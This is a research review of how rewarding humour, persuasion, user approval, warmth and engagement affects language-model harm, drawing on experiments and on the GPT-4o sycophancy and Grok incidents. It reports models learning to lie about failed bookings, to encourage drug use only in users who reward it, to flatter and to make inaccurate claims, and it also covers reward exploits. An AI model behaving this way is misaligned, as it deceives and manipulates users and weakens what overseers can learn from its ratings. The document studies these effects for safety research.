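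Further optimisation did not raise the rating. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better joke in each pair without a separate reward model, left it almost unchanged at 1,124. Weighting all 24 jokes by rank lowered it to 1,071. It is unclear how much of the original gain came from picking the best jokes. The two models that wrote the candidates were much larger than the one being trained, so fine-tuning on any ten of the 24 might have raised its rating.

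The selection changed the style of the training jokes. Each persona wrote a sixth of the candidates, but the neurotic wrote 27.5 per cent of the preferred jokes used for direct preference optimisation, the cynic 21 per cent, the optimist 9 per cent and the punster 5 per cent. *HumorGen* suggests that wholesome jokes lacked edge. But the neurotic, the most successful persona, had instructions to aim its anxiety at itself, so a joke can do well with this judge without targeting someone else.

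For their SemEval-2026 entry, Tikhonov and Ivanov trained the model that selected the jokes but not the models that wrote them. They had a language model describe how the jokes in each training pair differed, then condensed the descriptions into 17 features, such as a clear punchline, exaggeration and wordplay. To compare two new jokes, a language model judges which has more of each feature, and a statistical formula fitted to human choices uses those judgements to predict which joke people would choose.

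The features include dark humour and "Character-Driven Humor", which covers the use of established stereotypes. Tikhonov and Ivanov do not report how much weight the formula gives to either, so their paper does not show whether a stereotype improves a joke's chances of being selected. They also did not enter randomly chosen candidates from the same pool, so their success could be due more to the strength of the models that generated the jokes than to the selection.

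### What the studies recorded about harm

Larson reports no measure of toxicity or offence, although his simulated partner teased and swore, giving the model chances to do the same. He saved the conversations, so someone could still run a harm detector over them. But the laughter score rose so little that finding no change in harm would be weak evidence that rewarding laughter is safe. The LessWrong post does not measure harm either. Lange's analysis of faulty captions has categories for generic, off-topic, nonsensical and malformed ones, but none for offensive ones.

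*HumorGen* instructed every persona to avoid racism, sexism, slurs and mockery of vulnerable groups, but did not measure how much harmful content remained in its training jokes. The judge labelled a low share of losing jokes offensive. It could not give that label to winning jokes, so the overall share is unknown.

Some harmful jokes still got through. Given a headline about police stations without officers in Ethiopia, the fine-tuned model wrote a joke insulting Ethiopians' hygiene. In a side experiment, the researchers trained this model further on 998 jokes by a professional comedian, and its humour rating fell from 1,084 to 653. One of the five sample jokes they print from the retrained model responds to a headline about China with stir-fried rice, kung fu and chopsticks. A model can therefore produce a stereotype even after training that lowers its humour score. These are single examples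 with no harm rates to compare, so they do not show that either kind of training increased stereotyping.

Tikhonov and Ivanov recommend safety filtering but describe no such filter in their own system and report no toxicity results. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes another entry in the same competition. Its instructions banned slurs, stereotypes and mocking victims, and recommended self-deprecation or jokes about harmless objects.

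Tikhonov and Ivanov have published their candidate pools and rankings, so an inexpensive first test could compare the harm rate of the top-ranked jokes with that of all the candidates for the same prompts. This would measure the effect of choosing from up to 50 jokes, whereas Dogra and colleagues chose from five. It would not show what happens when a model is trained on the top-ranked jokes.

### How an empty shortcut can hide a harmful one

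A humour scorer can overrate text for including a bonus joke or an emoji as easily as for including an ethnic stereotype. Optimisation will favour whichever feature raises the score most among those the model already produces often enough. If that feature is a bonus joke or an emoji, harmful output may fall even though the scorer also favours harmful jokes.

Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's jokes are harmless and score 0, 10 per cent are harmful and score 1, and 10 per cent are harmless but end with a laughter cue and score 3. Ideal training at β = 1 raises the share of jokes with the cue to 65 per cent and reduces harmful jokes to 8.8 per cent. If the developer fixes the scorer so that jokes with the cue score 0, then trains the original model again at the same β, harmful jokes rise to 23 per cent.

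Fixing the scorer so that it no longer rewards empty cues makes the score a better measure of funniness, but it also removes an exploit that the model was using instead of harmful output. A harm rate measured with one version of a scorer may therefore not hold for the next. Anyone testing a humour reward for harm should also count empty cues, because a low harm rate might only mean that the model had found something easier to exploit.

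### A dose-response experiment

An experiment could measure how the strength of optimisation for humour affects harmful output. A researcher would draw 50 punchlines from a base model for each of several thousand set-ups, then fine-tune three copies of the model with the same number of examples and training steps. The first copy, the control, would train on a random punchline for each set-up, the second on the highest-scoring of five, and the third on the highest-scoring of all 50.

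The researcher would then have the copies write jokes for set-ups that none of them had seen, and measure the share that were harmful. If the first worked example were realistic and the copies closely imitated their training jokes, that share would be about 10 per cent after training on random punchlines, 16 per cent after training on best-of-five winners and 24 per cent after training on best-of-50 winners.

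The copy trained on random punchlines is the control. Training a model on a random sample of its own jokes should change those jokes very little, but it might weaken habits from earlier safety training, such as declining to write insults. If harm rose as much in this copy as in the others, the cause would be the tuning itself, not the score. The researcher could create the same control in a reinforcement-learning version by shuffling the scores among the jokes for each set-up.

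People who had no part in training the scorer would also need to rate the new jokes for funniness and offence. Their ratings would help show whether the scorer overrates harmful jokes or the audience prefers them.

An experiment would need about 500 jokes from each model, one per set-up, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful jokes from 10 to 16 per cent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800. The experiment would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. *HumorGen*'s main fine-tuning run took about seven minutes, so most of the cost would come from scoring the candidates and paying people to rate the results.

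## Training experiments with sales, votes, persuasion, approval and warmth

Researchers have come closer to that experiment with qualities other than humour. They have tuned models to win sales, votes and likes, change political opinions, earn users' approval or sound warm, and compared harm with and without the tuning. Harm usually rose, but only some of the study designs can show that the reward caused the rise.

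### Winning sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on three writing tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to produce persuasive or popular writing that stayed faithful to the source.

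For each source text, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who each chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. Their personas came from a collection of character biographies. El and Zou give Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest* as examples. The audience judged the messages without seeing the source text, so it could not check them for invented details.

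El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the message that most of the audience preferred from each pair. This is rejection sampling with two candidates, the fewest that allow any selection. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

The trained models mostly beat their untrained versions, by modest margins. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3 per cent of comparisons after training on the preferred messages, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent after training with text feedback. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, winning 50.1 per cent after training on the preferred messages and 50.5 per cent after training with text feedback.

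GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of harm. The disinformation check flagged any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. This check misses false claims that contain no numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which some candidates use.

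| Harm | Model | Before training | After training on preferred messages | After training with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
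| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's rate fell on the same task with both training methods, even though its posts became more popular.

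Some of the abstract's other figures do not belong together because they come from different training methods or models. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, from Llama trained on preferred messages, with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

### How much of the rise was chance

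Many of the increases amount to a few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57 per cent after training on preferred pitches, from about 9 misleading pitches to 15. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four. On a simple test that treats the messages as independent, only the increases in Qwen's social media disinformation are statistically significant. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from running the harm check three times and don't measure variation between training runs.

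Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons in the table, though the size of the increase varied. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Misrepresentation and populism again rose in every comparison, but the other harms did not. Overall, harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models mostly gained more popularity with this audience than with the first.

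El and Zou measured the untrained models again in the second set of experiments, which gives a rough idea of chance variation. The untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78 per cent in the first set and 5.86 per cent in the second. That gap is nearly as large as the fall after training in the first set. Llama's populism rate before training also differed between the two sets by 2.2 percentage points, more than it rose after training in the first set.

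Under text feedback, which added another task to the selection of preferred posts, Qwen's social media disinformation rose with both audiences, reaching 4.79 per cent each time. Training on preferred posts alone raised it with the first audience, but with the second it fell from 2.70 to 2.38 per cent. The largest effect therefore appeared most reliably with text feedback.

### The missing control

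El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen messages, which the proposed humour experiment would do. Their results therefore can't show how much of the rise in harm came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning itself.

Even if the audience had always preferred a post with an invented number, choosing between two posts could at most have doubled the share of such posts, from Qwen's 1.66 per cent to about 3.3 per cent of the training posts. The model trained on the chosen posts reached 3.97 per cent. With so few posts, the excess could easily be chance, but it could also be an effect of the fine-tuning itself.

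The audience's preferences also do not fit the simple explanation that less honest pitches sell more. For selection alone to raise Qwen's misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, the audience would have had to prefer misleading pitches to honest ones almost 80 per cent of the time, yet Qwen's sales barely increased.

### What real customers preferred

El and Zou tested whether the gain in sales also appeared with people recruited online. Participants compared a pitch Llama wrote before training with one it wrote after training with text feedback, and chose which would make them more likely to buy the product. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 38 participants and 49 products. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent win rate with simulated customers.

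The gain is probably real, though less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. That calculation assumes the 925 choices are independent, but they came from a few dozen people judging the same 49 products.

This test measured people's preferences but not harm. At Llama's misrepresentation rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading, so participants must have preferred its pitches mostly for other reasons.

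The same is true of the simulated audiences. Even if every additional Qwen post with an invented number won its comparison, when it would otherwise have won half the time, those posts would account for only about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in likes. Most of the gain came from something else in the writing, perhaps a more vivid or specific style that also made invented details slightly more common. In the roast example, too, one style produces both the high scores and the harm. If this explanation is right, a seller could remove the invented details and keep most of the sales.

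### Persuasion and factual accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (preprint July 2025; peer-reviewed version in *Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used people both to build their score and to test its effects. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that tried to change their view, then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the persuasive effect by comparing these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

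The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In the first, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

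| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

A language model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

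The reward-model experiment has the control that El and Zou's lacks. It randomly assigned participants to talk to the same Llama models either with or without reply selection. Selecting replies does not change the model itself, so the drop in accuracy cannot be a side effect of fine-tuning. It must come from the selection, including its effect on the rest of the conversation.

The smaller Llama model became substantially more persuasive, rising from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The loss of accuracy was modest for best-of-12 selection, which is much stronger than El and Zou's choice between two messages.

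Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the models more accurate but not more persuasive. Many of those conversations probably came from models more accurate than the ones being trained, which would explain the gain in accuracy. The reward model added less to the persuasive effect of commercial models, an average of 0.63 points across two experiments, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

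### Whether false claims persuade

Models can become less accurate as they become more persuasive, even when the inaccuracy isn't what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive when the model made more factual claims. Across prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

The most effective prompt told models to concentrate on facts and evidence. It raised the average persuasive effect from 8.34 points with a basic prompt to 10.60. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A participant would have heard roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two, and also many more claims that were accurate.

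The inaccuracy may be a by-product of having to produce many facts, because a model can run out of ones it knows. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all their experimental conditions, inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But the instruction to fabricate changed accuracy only slightly, so the test provides little evidence about wholesale lying.

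The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect on persuasion. Using the reward model to choose replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about a seventh of the gain. Some other feature of the chosen replies must also have made them more persuasive, and nobody has established whether that feature also lowered accuracy.

Commercial development may involve the same trade-off. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Both changes were much larger than those the reward model produced in Llama. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they could not tell whether a reward for persuasion was responsible.

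They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in their experiments. The model would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7 per cent of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0 per cent. This implies more than six inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

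All of these results come from paid participants, whose conversations typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People who can leave whenever they like may not read through 22 claims about housing policy. A model rewarded for keeping such people in the conversation might develop a different style and a different pattern of errors.

### Approval from users

A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already has a score it could use for training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what could happen if it did. They trained an early open model, Llama 3 8B, on conversations with simulated users, most of whom were played by another copy of the same model.

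Training ran in rounds, as in other reinforcement learning. In each round, the simulation labelled especially good and bad conversations. The researchers continued until the reward stopped rising.

They chose four situations in which harmful behaviour could earn approval:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement.
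- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, the simulation gives them a pleasant experience, which raises their later ratings.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion, and rewards agreement.

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The exceptions were some conversations about trying something harmful, and political ones, where it already tended to agree with the user. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned to encourage violence and drug use, leave out the dangers of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it sometimes claimed the booking had succeeded and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad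 weather in New York. Similar training also made several of Google's open Gemma-2 models behave more harmfully.

Repeated rounds help to explain how behaviour that was rare at first could end up in most replies. If each round doubled the odds of a harmful reply, the rate would rise from one in a thousand to more than 50 per cent after ten rounds. El and Zou's single round of choosing between two messages could not have had an effect that large.

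The four situations also involve different faults in the score. The user whose booking failed approves only because they do not know the truth, so better-informed feedback would remove the reward for lying. The user who wants encouragement to take drugs knows what the model has said and likes it, so a more accurate measure of that user's approval would still reward the harmful reply.

### Harm aimed at a small minority

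Most people seeking help would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. A minority, whom they called gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest, whom they called independent, gave sensible feedback.

The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the first group while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when that group made up only 2 per cent of users. The result held when other details in the users' backgrounds distinguished the groups, so the model did not need to be told who was gullible.

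Averaging the reward over all users would hide the incentive to give harmful replies. Suppose 2 per cent of users give a harmful reply +1 and the rest give it −1. The average reward is −0.96, so harmful replies appear to score badly. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can still raise its reward by giving harmful replies only to the users who like them. The theory therefore compares harmful and harmless outputs for the same prompt, which here includes the user's background.

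The same averaging affects safety tests. If the model harmed every user in the 2 per cent and nobody else, its overall harm rate would be only 2 per cent. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with this mixture of users scored no worse than the original. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harm often showed little change on these tests.

If fine-tuning had simply worn away the model's safety training, harmful output should have increased with both groups of users. It appeared mainly with the users who rewarded it, which is good evidence that the reward was the cause. But the researchers wrote that reward into the simulation, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

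Williams and colleagues also asked models trained this way to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who read it might be reassured, even though the training had rewarded only approval. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of any intention to manipulate.

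### What followed the user-feedback experiments

Williams and colleagues did not train on real users' feedback, which would have been expensive and, in these situations, ethically difficult. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback could teach models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions.

Williams and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Shapira and colleagues have since tested public reward models and found that scores learned from real preferences can also favour agreement with a user's false belief, so the incentive in the political conversations is not limited to the simulation. OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of its sycophancy, which showed that the concern applies to a widely used product as well as to simulations.

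### Warmth without a reward

Models can also become less accurate when developers train them to sound friendlier. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) studied this with GPT-4o and four open models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, and then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

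This training taught the models to imitate warm text and involved no reward. The researchers used a warmth score only to check progress and choose which stage of training to test. The score measures whether a reply seems more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Errors rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task.

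The abstract gives a larger increase, 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and types of question. The average increase reached that range only in some conditions. For instance, the gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. About two thirds of this increase would be expected from their higher error rate on ordinary questions. The rest suggests that warmth training made the models more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, as well as less accurate in general.

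### Separating warmth from fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, which they defined as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before this training. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79 per cent of the test conditions.

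The cold-style control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on these conversations was itself responsible for the loss of accuracy. This evidence is strongest for the two open models, because the researchers used identical training settings for the warm and cold versions. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for the cold version, so each training step changed the model less. This alone could have kept its accuracy closer to the original.

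Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but the increase in errors fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in knowledge in the smallest Llama model. They refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed the increase in errors.

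It is less certain that a warm tone was responsible. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025, preprint) includes the rewriting instructions, which required GPT-4o to preserve every fact but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. Some rewritten replies may have softened a correction or expressed agreement along with sympathy. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten replies, a little over 1 per cent of the total, with the originals, so they could have missed occasional changes of this kind.

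The cold style could also have improved accuracy by encouraging direct answers. A third set of replies, reworded without making them warmer or colder, would have helped separate the two effects. Instructing three of the original models to be warm also increased errors in some tests, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and inaccuracy may go together in the human writing from which models learn. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so a model trained to sound like a friend might do the same even if every training reply is accurate. Similarly, training on harmless jokes might also strengthen any other habits that accompany joking in ordinary writing. None of the humour projects has tested this, and measuring the reward gap would not detect the effect, because the harm would come from associations the model already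 had.

### How well each design isolates the reward

| Study | What the training favoured | Harm that rose | Size of the rise | Does the design isolate the reward as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Messages that simulated audiences preferred | Misrepresentation, populist language, disinformation and unsafe encouragement | At most from 1.66% to 4.79%; other rises were small, and Llama's social media disinformation fell | No. No model trained on randomly chosen messages |
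| Hackenburg and colleagues | Replies that a reward model expected to change opinions | Inaccurate claims | 2.22 percentage points | Yes. Participants were assigned at random to the same models with or without selection |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' approval | Deception, harmful encouragement and extreme agreement | From rare in most situations to reliably learned within a few rounds | Mostly. Harm was aimed at users who rewarded it, but the simulation built in that reward |
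| Ibrahim and colleagues | Imitation of warm replies, with no reward | Factual errors and agreement with false beliefs | 7.43 points on ordinary questions and 11 with a false belief | Not applicable. The cold-style control points to the warm training text |

In the best-controlled test of a reward learned from real people, accuracy fell by about two points, one of the smaller effects. The most extreme behaviour appeared where researchers had arranged for users to reward it and trained over many rounds. These differences do not show that more optimisation pressure causes more harm, because the studies also used different models and measured different things. No study trained otherwise identical models at several levels of pressure.

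Hackenburg and colleagues' models became more accurate after fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned to be cold mostly kept or improved their accuracy. Fine-tuning alone can therefore raise or lower harm, depending on the training text. The control missing from El and Zou's study could have shown that the audience's choices added less harm than the table suggests, or that they added more and the fine-tuning itself partly offset it.

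## What deployed chatbots and feeds have shown

Experiments can isolate the effect of a score, but most use simulated users or paid participants. Failures in released products show that similar harm reaches the public. These failures are weaker evidence about the cause, because companies often change several things at once and publish little data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

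According to the longer post, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

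Two changes that are each safe alone can be harmful together. Suppose flattering replies score 0.2 less than frank ones, and each change raises their relative score by 0.15. With either change alone, flattering replies still score 0.05 less than frank ones, so weak tuning reduces flattery. With both changes, they score 0.10 more, so tuning increases it.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. Its automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update despite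 the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much people use the product. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should get better ratings whether its replies have become more helpful or only more agreeable.

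After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to reduce the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users saw the new version before OpenAI restored the previous one, so there is little doubt that something in the update caused the change in behaviour. How much the thumbs ratings contributed is much less certain. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates, the weights of the reward signals or a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. There is also some doubt about how new the signal was, because the shorter of OpenAI's two posts describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of training. OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis by people with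 access to the system, and the company called it an early assessment.

OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. If so, the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment but not what they would value later. Predicting thumbs ratings more accurately would not fix this. Williams and colleagues had pointed to this risk in their simulations.

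Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials went well. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the withdrawal, so its posts contain no evidence of how well the changes worked.

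### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) documented a series of antisemitic replies that Grok posted on 8 July 2025. It responded to a surname of Ashkenazi Jewish origin with offensive stereotypes. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", and later described the name as satire.

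xAI apologised that Friday and blamed a change to Grok's instructions, in a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had accidentally added a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find which of them were responsible and identified three:

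- Grok should tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes caused Grok to express unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user. They also caused it to reinforce hate speech already in the conversation.

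The incident involved pressure to be engaging, but xAI did not indicate that it had trained Grok on an engagement score. In a fuller copy of its statement, preserved on a third-party website, xAI (2025) attributed the failure to code outside the language model. The incident therefore resembles Dogra and colleagues' test of comedian personas, in which instructions alone made some models' jokes more toxic. The outdated instructions also allowed Grok to make jokes when appropriate, but xAI did not list that line among the causes, so the incident is not good evidence that asking for humour was responsible.

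Removing instructions one at a time can identify a cause more directly than OpenAI's review of its update did. But xAI did not publish how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each instruction. The instruction to be engaging also made several other demands, so its effect cannot be attributed to the word "engaging" alone. In a thread that already contained hate speech, the instruction to match the tone of a post might have been enough to produce hateful replies.

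Before xAI published its explanation, NPR reported a different one. It said the company had updated Grok's system prompt over the weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday 8 July. The timing fits xAI's account better, because the problem peaked the day after the outdated instructions appeared. But both sets of instructions may have been active that day and could have reinforced each other. xAI then removed both and temporarily disabled Grok on X, so we can't tell from when the posts stopped which set contributed more.

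xAI's public explanation also changed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a post from Grok's account on 8 July that referred to training and to updating the model. The later statement put the fault entirely outside the model.

Neo-Nazi accounts also contributed by goading Grok, although it made some Nazi references without being goaded. In 2016, users baited an earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it, so this kind of failure does not depend on xAI's particular instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

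xAI deleted the outdated instructions and tested the repaired system on simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and new checks before release. Instructions to hold people's attention were not limited to the deleted code. 404 Media reported on an exposed prompt for one of Grok's companion characters, which described a "crazy conspiracist" and told it to keep the human engaged with follow-up questions. The prompt is evidence of what xAI asked for, but not of any resulting harm.

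### Social feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement is similar to best-of-N selection, except that people write the candidates, so no fine-tuning is involved. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including reposting a tweet, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared that ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten in the user's personalised feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

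The researchers used each person's chronological feed as the comparison, which accounted for whom that person had chosen to follow. They did not randomly assign people to different feeds. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| What participants rated | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
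| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger after a tweet | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anger after a political tweet | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

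If the anger ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random tweet from the personalised feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent for political tweets. Participants might have misjudged the tweet authors' emotions because of their own politics, but labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed. But Milli and colleagues found that users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a faulty proxy for what users said they wanted to see. Predicting engagement more accurately would not correct this, because people also engage with posts that annoy them.

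The researchers next tested a ranking based on what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. This selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to political opponents than the personalised feed.

But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Replacing the engagement score therefore left a second problem, users' willingness to see hostility aimed at other people. Benign violation theory predicts a similar pattern for jokes.

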